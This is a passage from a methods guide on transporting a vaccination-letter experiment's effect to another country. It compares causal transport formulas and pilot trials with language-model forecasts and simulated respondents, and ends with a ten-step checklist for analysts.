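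### Training on experiments instead of surveys

A developer can also fine-tune a model on experimental data. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, built the SocSci210 dataset from 210 American experiments, with 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants. Each training example contains a person's demographic details, the version of the experiment they saw, and their response. The experimenters assigned the versions at random, so the data don't have the confounding of an ordinary survey.

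Kolluri and colleagues trained on 170 studies and tested on the other 40. Fine-tuning reduced the Wasserstein distance between one Qwen model's answers and the human ones by 26%, from 0.205 to 0.151. GPT-4o scored 0.174. A uniform guess scores 0.203, so the Qwen model was no better than that before fine-tuning. Afterwards it was about two thirds of the way from a uniform guess to 0.125, which they estimate is the lowest distance possible given sampling noise.

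The 26% gain is in descriptive fit, now measured separately for every version of each experiment. The two-arm bound applies because the error in an arm's average can't exceed the Wasserstein distance. If both arms have a distance of 0.151 on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated effect could be off by up to 0.30, or 30 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome.

The gains were much larger when the model had trained on other versions of the same experiment. For a Llama model, the distance on unseen versions fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063, which is below the estimated noise level of 0.090. A model could achieve much of this reduction by repeating the answers from the versions it had seen, so the reduction doesn't necessarily mean that it can predict responses to new treatments. A model that repeated those answers would, like Model A, fit well in both arms and still miss the whole effect.

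The data are also entirely American, and Kolluri and colleagues didn't test their models on other populations. Fine-tuning on experiments from many countries would suit the ministry better, if enough of those experiments used comparable treatments.

### What justifies relying on a forecast

A transport formula is derived from a causal diagram, and if the diagram is right, the formula gives the effect in this particular target country, however unusual the country or the message. A forecast has no such derivation, so the ministry has to rely on a record of how far off the model's forecasts have usually been on similar questions asked in the same way. That record is a fair guide if the ministry's question could just as well have been one of the test questions.

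The tests cover only interventions that researchers thought worth registering and reporting. Vivalt started with 14,103 questions, and only about a tenth passed the matching and quality checks. Few of the measured or forecast effects were harmful, so the tests provide little evidence on whether a model would predict that a message would backfire, as one did in Taiwan. Forecasts also tended to be better when registrations were longer, so a ministry with a one-page plan may get worse forecasts. The results are also for one version of a model, and Bickley notes that companies can change or retire models without notice.

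Even an excellent forecasting record doesn't make the effect identified. The low-trust and silent-trust countries match on every figure the ministry has, so a model given only those figures will give the same forecast for both. If the two accounts are equally likely, even the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, 7.0 points, will be wrong by 2 points either way, and the ministry still won't know which country it is in.

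The track record shows how often the method fails in practice. This is an advantage over a diagram, because a derivation can't show how often analysts draw the wrong one. But researchers could compile a record for diagrams too, and Jin and colleagues partly did so when they found that ranges based on reweighting missed too often.

#### Keeping the test results out of the training data

*Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on econometric uses of these models, says that inference from their predictions is valid only if no test results have leaked into the training data. The model is useful because its training data covers other experiments, but if that data also includes the results of the test experiments, the test is a misleading guide to how well the model will predict the answer to the ministry's question, which nobody has written down yet.

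Even limited leakage could make Astra's forecasts look much more accurate than they are. If Astra had seen the results of 7 of its 21 papers and forecast them perfectly, its overall mean squared error of 0.021 would mean an error of 0.032 on the other 14, which is hardly better than the 0.035 from using the other papers' average.

Testing a model on papers published after its training cutoff doesn't rule out earlier exposure to their results, because economics papers often circulate for years before a journal prints them. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy was highest for papers from 2024, after GPT-4o's cutoff of October 2023, but earlier versions of those papers may have been in its training data. Vivalt searched for the first public trace of each result and excluded studies whose findings had appeared earlier in a seminar abstract, on slides or in the press. The models recalled some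 results from the excluded studies but reported none for the papers that remained. Vivalt also removed the most accurately forecast papers one by one, up to about half of them. Each model still forecast better than a baseline that used the average of the other remaining papers.

The questions can also contain hints about the answer. The plan for the nursing-home study included pilot findings, among them differences of 15, 11 and 20 points between racial groups. Papers whose plans included pilot findings supplied 611 of Astra's 862 questions. With those papers excluded, Astra's error was 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the other papers' average, so the pilot findings don't explain its advantage.

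### Combining experiments from several countries

Reading many trials could help in a way that averaging them can't, because several experiments may together identify an effect that none of them identifies alone (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013, *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*).

Suppose the letter works only by telling people where to get vaccinated. People in Country A treat official letters much as people in the target country do, but they have to pay for the vaccine, which is free in the target country. The vaccine is also free in Country B, but people there throw most official letters away. Researchers in Country B have also run an experiment in which they told a random half of the participants in person where to get vaccinated.

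| | Country A | Country B | Target country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know where to go, with the letter | 50% | 30% | 50%, as in A |
| Know where to go, without it | 20% | 20% | 20%, as in A |
| Vaccinated, if they know | 25% | 60% | 60%, as in B |
| Vaccinated, if they don't | 20% | 40% | 40%, as in B |
| Effect of the letter | 1.5 points | 2.0 points | 6.0 points |

Neither country's result can simply be copied. In A's selection diagram a square points at vaccination, and in B's a square points at knowing where to go. But each country supplies the step that the other lacks:

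P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_A(z | do(x)) · P_B(y | do(z))

where x is the letter, z is knowing where to go and y is vaccination. With the letter, the vaccination rate in the target country is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%. Without it, the rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%. The formula also assumes that nothing hidden affects both knowing where to go and getting vaccinated.

The effect of 6 points is three times as large as the largest effect in either letter trial. A forecaster who had read only the headline results would probably predict about 2 points.

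Bareinboim and Pearl also give a more complicated example that combines experiments in two source countries with ordinary observations from the target. Their algorithm finds a formula whenever one exists. But if the letter's effect can't be transported from one country that charges for the vaccine, adding trials in nine more countries with the same selection diagram won't change that.

For a model's forecast to have the backing of this theory, the model would have to keep track of

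- which country each result came from,
- whether a figure came from an experiment or from mere observation,
- the results for each step between the message and the outcome, not only the final effect, and
- which mechanisms each country shares with the target.

The model would then have to combine the results according to the formula. Its training doesn't require this. A capable model might do it anyway, particularly if the prompt describes the countries well, but an analyst can't tell from a forecast of 6 points whether it did. It is safer to have the model search for trial reports and extract the figures, and have the analyst check them against the reports and do the calculation. The estimate then depends on the trials and the diagram rather than on the model's judgement.

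### Does forecasting well require a causal model?

A supporter of survey-fitted models might reply that any model that predicts well in enough different places must have learned what causes what. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a theorem along these lines in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), for an agent that adapts its decisions when its environment changes. The agent's regret is how much worse its decisions are than the best possible ones. If the regret stays below some bound under a large enough set of changes, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates the data. The model is exact if the agent's decisions are always optimal.

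A forecaster makes it easier to see why. Suppose it forecasts the vaccination rate f, the true rate is p, and its penalty is the squared difference between f and each person's outcome, 1 for vaccinated and 0 for not. Then

regret = (f − p)²

A regret of at most 0.0001 means that the forecast is within 1 percentage point of the true rate. If this holds both when everyone gets the message and when nobody does, the difference between the two forecasts is within 2 percentage points of the message's effect. Since anyone can estimate the effect by subtracting one forecast from the other, the forecaster must in some sense contain it. If the forecasts are also this accurate when trust, age and the other variables are changed, an observer could work out how those variables affect vaccination too.

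The changes in Richens and Everitt's theorem are interventions, and a survey-fitted model hasn't been shown to predict well under those. Its fit shows that it predicts well in one country. Testing it on held-out countries adds some variety, but no experimenter sent the message to anyone in those surveys. A model could describe all the surveys perfectly and still be wrong about the message's effect, which is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. Richens and Everitt's theorem therefore doesn't show that a good descriptive fit produces causal knowledge.

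Vivalt's test comes closer, because nearly every question is about an intervention. But it measures average error over a few interventions in each of many unrelated settings, while the theorem requires low regret under every change in a large set applied to one system. A forecaster could achieve a low average error from rough generalisations, such as that information alone seldom changes behaviour much. The ministry could check the theorem's condition for the target country only by sending the message there and measuring the result, which would give it the effect without the theorem.

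## Adding human data from the target country and bounding the remaining error

The ministry can measure the message's effect directly by running a small trial in the target country. It would send the message to a few hundred randomly chosen people, withhold it from a few hundred others, and count vaccinations at the end of the season. This pilot needs no assumption about how the two countries differ, but its result will be imprecise. A language model might help make the estimate more precise.

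### Replacing people or calibrating against them

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of using simulated people. In the heuristic approach, researchers show that a model's answers resemble human answers in one setting, then treat simulated and real people as interchangeable in a related setting where they have no human data. In statistical calibration, they collect some human answers in the setting they are studying, measure the error in the model's predictions, and correct for it.

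The plan to question ten thousand simulated citizens is heuristic, and a good validation result supports it less than it seems to. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A model that nearly always finds an effect will agree with most successful experiments, but the ministry can't rely on it to identify a letter that has no effect.

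High accuracy doesn't justify the heuristic approach either. Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan prove in *Large Language Models* that even if a model's errors never exceed some small amount, they can still bias an estimate when they vary with the variables the researcher is studying. If the researcher regresses the model's answers on a variable W, then

coefficient from the model's answers = true coefficient + coefficient from regressing the model's errors on W

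In an experiment, W is whether a person got the message. The last term is zero only if the average error is the same in both arms, as Perkowski assumes. Comparing effects between groups leaves more room for bias. To learn how much better the message works on people who trust the authority than on those who don't, the ministry has to compare four averages, one with and one without the message for each group. If every average is within 2 points of the truth, the comparison can still be off by 8 points. In the source trial, the two groups' effects differed by only 10 points.

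Ludwig and colleagues had several models sort 10,000 bills from the US Congress by topic, then related the topics to facts about each bill's sponsor. Changing only the model or the prompt changed the results markedly. They propose having people label a random sample, estimating the model's error on that sample and subtracting it. (Their printed formula adds the error, but the text says to subtract it.) With 250 human labels for 5,000 bills, the corrected estimates were reliably unbiased and more precise than estimates from the 250 labels alone. They conclude that simulated people can amplify a human sample but not fully replace it. The ministry will probably see a smaller gain in precision, because a bill's topic is much easier to predict than whether someone will get vaccinated.

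### Combining a pilot with a simulation

The same correction works for an experiment, and the general method is called prediction-powered inference. The analyst runs the model on each pilot participant, and also on a large pool of other people from the same population. Then

corrected effect = (S₁ − S₀) + (H₁ − s₁) − (H₀ − s₀)

where 1 means with the message and 0 without it. S is the simulated vaccination rate in the large pool, H is the real rate among pilot participants, and s is the simulated rate for those same participants.

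Model A predicted 42% vaccination in both arms, so its simulated effect was zero. If vaccination rates in the pilot are 45% with the message and 40% without it, the human-minus-simulated differences are +3 and −2 points. The corrected effect is then 0 + 3 − (−2) = 5 points.

Rearranging the formula shows why a bad model doesn't bias the result:

corrected effect = (H₁ − H₀) + (S₁ − s₁) − (S₀ − s₀)

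The first bracket is the ordinary result of the pilot. The other two adjust for chance differences between the participants and the pool, and are zero on average because both come from the same population. Suppose the people who got the message happened to be keener on vaccines than most, and the model predicts a rate of 44% for them and 42% for the pool. The formula then lowers the treated group's rate by 2 points.

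If the model's predictions have little to do with what people do, this adjustment only adds noise, so the analyst multiplies it by a weight λ. With a very large pool, the variance of the corrected rate in an arm with n participants is

(σ_Y² − 2λ·Cov(Y, m) + λ²·σ_m²) / n

where Y is a person's real outcome, m is the model's prediction for that person, and the σ² terms are their variances. The best weight is λ = Cov(Y, m)/σ_m², which gives

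(1 − ρ²)·σ_Y² / n

where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes within the arm. The variance therefore falls by the squared correlation. For a pilot with 500 people per arm and vaccination rates of 40% and 45%, the standard error without a model is

√((0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 500) = 0.031, or 3.1 points

| Correlation ρ | Standard error, best weight | People per arm needed for this without a model | Standard error, λ = 1 |
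|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 3.1 points | 500 | – |
| 0.3 | 3.0 points | about 550 | 3.7 points |
| 0.6 | 2.5 points | about 780 | 2.8 points |

The last column assumes that predictions vary as much as outcomes do. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) shows that the unweighted correction then makes the estimate less precise than the pilot alone whenever the correlation is below 0.5.

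#### How large the correlation is in practice

Arbour and colleagues measured how much a language model's predictions reduce the variance of an estimated effect. They used two experiments, with 600 people each, on whether making organ donation or green energy the default changes people's choices. They gave GPT-5.4 a profile of about 127,000 characters for each person, but its predictions correlated only 0.13 and 0.37 with the real choices. With the best weights on the predictions, the variance fell by 2% and 14%. With full weight (λ = 1), it rose by 36% and 8%. They also used the model to fill in each person's outcome under the condition that person didn't face. This gave effects of −28 and −20 percentage points, while the experiments had found +4 and +25.

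Other studies have found similar gains. Hullman and colleagues describe one that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones, which gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions, roughly what a correlation of 0.35 would produce. They also report gains of up to 14% for *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which tested only American surveys in English.

A survey-fitted model could do worse than this in the ministry's pilot, because Wang found that almost all of the models' accuracy came from the name of the country, and everyone in the pilot lives in the same country.

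Past behaviour may be a better predictor than a language model. In an experiment on an online platform, Arbour and colleagues found that a language model's predictions reduced the variance by 1.3%, while the same outcome measured before the experiment reduced it by 15.5%. Using both reduced it by 16.4%. If the ministry's records show who got vaccinated last year, it should start with those. Arbour and colleagues recommend including any predictor as a control variable in an ordinary regression, which estimates its weight from the data, so a useless predictor gets a weight near zero and does almost no harm.

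Van Loon and Kanopka's *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* derives a family of such estimators that are unbiased even in small samples. Their software guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), suggests measuring the correlation in a first round of about 100 people before dividing the budget between people and predictions. In its example, the budget is $5,000, each human answer costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. The best design uses 970 people and 7,500 simulated ones, so 97% of the money goes to people, even though the invented predictions correlate with outcomes at about 0.77 and 0.64.

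When the treatment is a letter, adding people to the trial may cost little more than postage. A margin of error of 2 percentage points requires about 4,700 people per arm without a model, and about 4,300 with a model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the real outcomes. A ministry that can count vaccinations in its own records may find it easier to send the extra letters than to use a model.

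### Why the source trial can't supply the correction

Without a pilot, the model's error can be estimated from the source trial, where real and simulated effects are both available, but applying that estimate to the target country assumes the error is the same in both. Suppose the real effect in the source trial is 9.0 points and the model simulates 6.0, a shortfall of 3.0. If the model simulates 3.0 points for the target country, adding the shortfall gives 6.0.

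The error of this estimate is

estimate − true effect = shortfall in the source country − shortfall in the target country

so the correction works only if the model's error carries over. If trust really is low in the target country, the true effect is 5.0 and the shortfall there is 2.0. Under silent trust, where people trust the authority but don't say so, the true effect is 9.0 and the shortfall is 6.0. The ministry would calculate 6.0 points either way.

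A selection diagram with the model's error as a node shows what the analyst has to assume:

```
        ■                             ■
        │                             │
        ▼                             ▼
   real outcome  ───►  error  ◄───  simulated answer
        ▲                             ▲
        │                             │
        └─────  profile, message  ────┘
```

The left square means that people with the same profile respond differently in the two countries. The right square means that the model answers differently for the same profile, for example because the prompt names a different country. Holding the profile and the message fixed does not block the path from either square to the error.

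The analyst can remove the right square by leaving the country out of the prompt. Removing the left square requires assuming that similar people respond alike in both countries, which is the same assumption needed to reweight the source trial. An analyst who can defend that assumption can transport the trial's own results without using the model's error. The correction could still work with both squares in place if the model's answers changed between countries by exactly as much as people's do, but a diagram doesn't show the sizes of those changes.

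The available evidence suggests that errors vary between countries. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compares simulated and real averages across the 27 EU member states. If a model's error were the same everywhere, the two would correlate perfectly. For three survey indices, the correlations were 0.63 to 0.70 for Claude and 0.19 to 0.48 for GPT. Errors in the spread of answers vary even more. Ziaei found that simulated answers kept 70–87% of the human spread for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, but only 11% for Nigeria. Stretching the answers by a quarter would be about right for a country at 80%, while Nigeria's would need stretching ninefold.

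More source data won't help. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) considers a model whose answers converge to the source country's group averages μₖ. In a target country with averages μ′ₖ and group shares p′ₖ, the model keeps an extra squared error of

Σₖ p′ₖ · (μ′ₖ − μₖ)²

however large the source survey becomes.

### Personas and an unrepresentative sample

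A pilot may attract unusual volunteers. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed an estimator for this kind of problem. They wanted to know how a target population would rate an AI system's output when the available human raters were unrepresentative and the model's personas were inaccurate. Their estimator has two ingredients:

- a predictor, trained on the human answers, that uses people's characteristics and the persona's answer to predict each person's real answer;
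- weights that make the people who answered resemble the target population.

The estimate is the average prediction in the target population plus the weighted average of the predictor's errors among the people who answered.

Suppose 52% of people who trust the authority get vaccinated after getting the message, and 42% of the rest. Trusting people make up 70% of the sample but only 30% of the population, so the correct rate is 0.3 × 52 + 0.7 × 42 = 45%. A poor predictor says 48% for everyone. It is 4 points too low for trusting people and 6 too high for the rest, so with the right weights the estimate is

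48 + 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 6 = 45%

With the wrong weights but a perfect predictor, the errors are all zero and the estimate is again 45%. The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the weights or the predictor is good enough. If the analyst uses the poor predictor without reweighting, the estimate is 49%, the same as the raw sample average. To estimate an intervention effect, the analyst would do the calculation once for each arm and take the difference.

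Guerdan and colleagues assume "no concept drift", meaning that people with the same recorded characteristics give the same distribution of answers in both populations. If that assumption fails, the estimator can be wrong even with a perfect predictor and perfect weights. For example, if the ministry used the source trial as its sample and trust was not recorded, the estimator would return 45% when the true rate was 49%. The assumption is much easier to accept when both the volunteers and the population live in the target country, so the method suits an imperfect pilot better than a transfer between countries.

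### Deciding without a trial in the target country

If the ministry can't run a pilot, it can still ask how wrong its assumption would have to be to change the decision. Reweighting the source trial by trust gave an estimated effect of 5.0 points. If the effect within each trust group differs between the countries by at most d points, the target effect lies between 5.0 − d and 5.0 + d, because it is an average of the group effects.

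If the campaign pays for itself at 3 points, the decision is safe as long as d is below 2. At 2, the range is 3.0 to 7.0 and the worst case only breaks even, so a larger d could overturn the decision. Sampling error lowers this limit. If chance alone could have raised the estimate from 4.2 to 5.0, the ministry can tolerate a d of only 1.2. The limit is higher if the ministry is confident about the trusting group and doubts only the other 70% of adults. For them, d can reach almost 2.9, since 0.7 × 2.9 is about 2.

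Silent trust would cause an error of 5.7 points among people who say they distrust the authority, well beyond any of these limits. The effect in that group would be 7.7 points instead of 2. This error happens to favour the campaign, but the ministry can't count on that being true of other errors.

Data can help the ministry choose d. If the source trial covered several regions, the ministry can see how much the effect within each trust group varied between regions, and two countries will probably differ by at least that much. Jin and colleagues use the measured difference in who took part to bound the unmeasured difference in how people responded. In their replication data, prediction ranges built this way contained the results about as often as they should, and were much narrower than worst-case ranges. But the ministry can't read d directly from a change in the trust share, because the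 method works only on the standardised scale they use. The method may also fail if one study recruits students and the next recruits only middle-aged people.

#### Using trials from several countries

A single d treats every difference between the countries alike. The sensitivity framework that Boyarsky and colleagues published in November 2026 lets the analyst make separate assumptions about prices, earlier campaigns and other features of a country. It models the average outcome in each arm as

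g(individual characteristics) + β₁·c₁ + β₂·c₂ + …

where the c's describe the country and g can take any form. Where the trials can't determine the β's, the framework keeps every set of values that fits the trials and the analyst's assumptions. It then reports the smallest and largest target effects among them.

In the earlier example, the effect was 8 points where vaccines are free and there had been no campaign, and 2 points where people pay and there had already been a campaign. In the target country, people pay but there has been no campaign. If a charge changes the effect by θ₁ and an earlier campaign changes it by θ₂, the trials show only that θ₁ + θ₂ = −6. The target effect is 8 + θ₁.

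| Assumption | Target effect |
|---|---|
| None | Any value |
| Neither feature makes the message work better | 2 to 8 points |
| Neither changes the effect by more than 5 points | 3 to 7 points |
| Neither changes the effect by more than 4 points | 4 to 6 points |
| Neither changes the effect by more than 3 points | 5 points |
| Neither changes the effect by more than 2 points | Impossible, given the trials |

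The third row is enough for a campaign that needs 3 points, so the ministry's advisers can debate whether 5 points is a reasonable limit. That is a much narrower question than whether the countries are "similar enough". The last row shows that trial results can contradict an assumption that sounds cautious.

Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the range. Besides limiting the size and direction of effects, an analyst can assume that interactions, such as the extra effect of combining a charge with a campaign, are no larger than the direct effects. The framework includes no test of its main assumption, that country features add the same amount for everyone in an arm. If a charge deters only people who distrust the authority, the true effect could lie outside the range.

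### Choosing where to run a pilot

A ministry that can afford a pilot in only a few regions has to choose them. Several methods exist, and Bouyamourn (2026), in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, reviews three of them:

- Tipton's method divides the regions into similar groups and picks some from each.
- Egami and Lee pick regions so that a weighted average of them resembles each region left out.
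- Olea and colleagues pick regions so that the others are as close as possible to a chosen one.

Bouyamourn's own method starts from a specific suspected difference between regions, such as better clinics in those willing to take part, and picks the regions that limit the worst error a difference in that direction could cause. All four methods require regions with similar measured characteristics to have similar effects.

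Evidence is mixed on whether selecting trial sites carefully works better than choosing them at random. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) used data from South Asia to compare policies based on trials in different places. Policies based on randomly chosen sites, or on the sites with the largest expected effects, did much worse than those based on the best sites. But in a test with microcredit trials, *AExGym* (2024) found that a standard optimal-design method was worse than random choice at predicting whether effects elsewhere would be positive or negative. I therefore expect picking sites at random within a few groups of similar regions to be a sensible default for estimating a national average. To learn how an effect varies, Dehejia and colleagues recommend new experiments in the places that differ most from those already studied.

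More specifically, the ministry wants to know whether trust in the authority is low or just goes unreported. Both accounts predict a 12-point effect among people who say they trust the authority, but their predictions differ by 5.7 points among people who say they don't. A pilot of only the second group needs about 2,300 people per arm for a margin of error of half that gap. A pilot of the whole population, where the accounts predict effects of 5.0 and 9.0 points, needs about 4,700 per arm for a margin of half the gap.

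A ministry with many survey questions to calibrate can also reduce the number of human answers it needs. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) predicts from a question's wording how hard the model's answers will be to correct, and assigns more people to the hard questions. When trained on one survey and tested on another, this method reduced the mean squared error by 9.6%, compared with 14.1% for a perfect allocation.

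### A checklist for the analyst

1. **Define the effect and the decision.** Write down who would get the message, what counts as the outcome, and the smallest effect that would justify the campaign. Stop if no plausible result would change the decision. Report the threshold before calculating anything.

2. **Find a measured effect in a source country.** It should come from a randomised experiment, or from a survey that measured every confounder. If neither exists, go straight to a pilot in the target country (step 8). Report the effect for each group, with its margin of error.

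3. **Draw the selection diagram.** Give a reason for every missing square, especially the one on the outcome. If no transport formula exists, don't calculate one anyway: use bounds or run a pilot. Publish the diagram with the estimate so that critics can add squares.

4. **Check that the groups match.** Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, list the conditions for transporting an effect, including equal effects within groups and overlap. Limit the claim to the groups the trial covered. If a survey question may mean something different in the target country, run a list experiment or ask several related questions there first.

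5. **Describe the target population.** Use a census or a real survey. If only a model's estimate is available, repeat the calculation over the whole plausible range of shares, and pay for a survey if the decision changes within it. Report where the shares came from.

6. **Calculate the transported effect.** Report it next to the unadjusted source effect. Try both reweighting and a regression that predicts each group's outcomes. In a simulation by Frattini and colleagues, both recovered the true effect, but reweighting was much less precise.

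7. **Bound the remaining error.** Report the value of d at which the decision would change, and the reasons for thinking the true difference is smaller. If the whole plausible range is on one side of the threshold, stop here and decide. Otherwise, collect data in the target country.

8. **Run a pilot.** Assign the message at random and count actual vaccinations. Choose the people and the sample size that best separate the explanations still in dispute. Report the plain difference between the arms first, even if a later adjustment makes it more precise.

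9. **Add the model's predictions, if they help.** Fix the model and the prompt before seeing the outcomes, and include the predictions as a control variable alongside past vaccination. Report the correlation within each arm and the standard error with and without the model. Leave the model out if it makes no practical difference.

10. **Label any uncorrected simulation as exploratory.** An analyst can use one to choose which letters to pilot, or to find a confusing sentence before thousands of people read it. If a simulated effect appears in the report to the minister, put the model's record on comparable experiments next to it, and don't use it to fill a gap left by steps 2 to 8.
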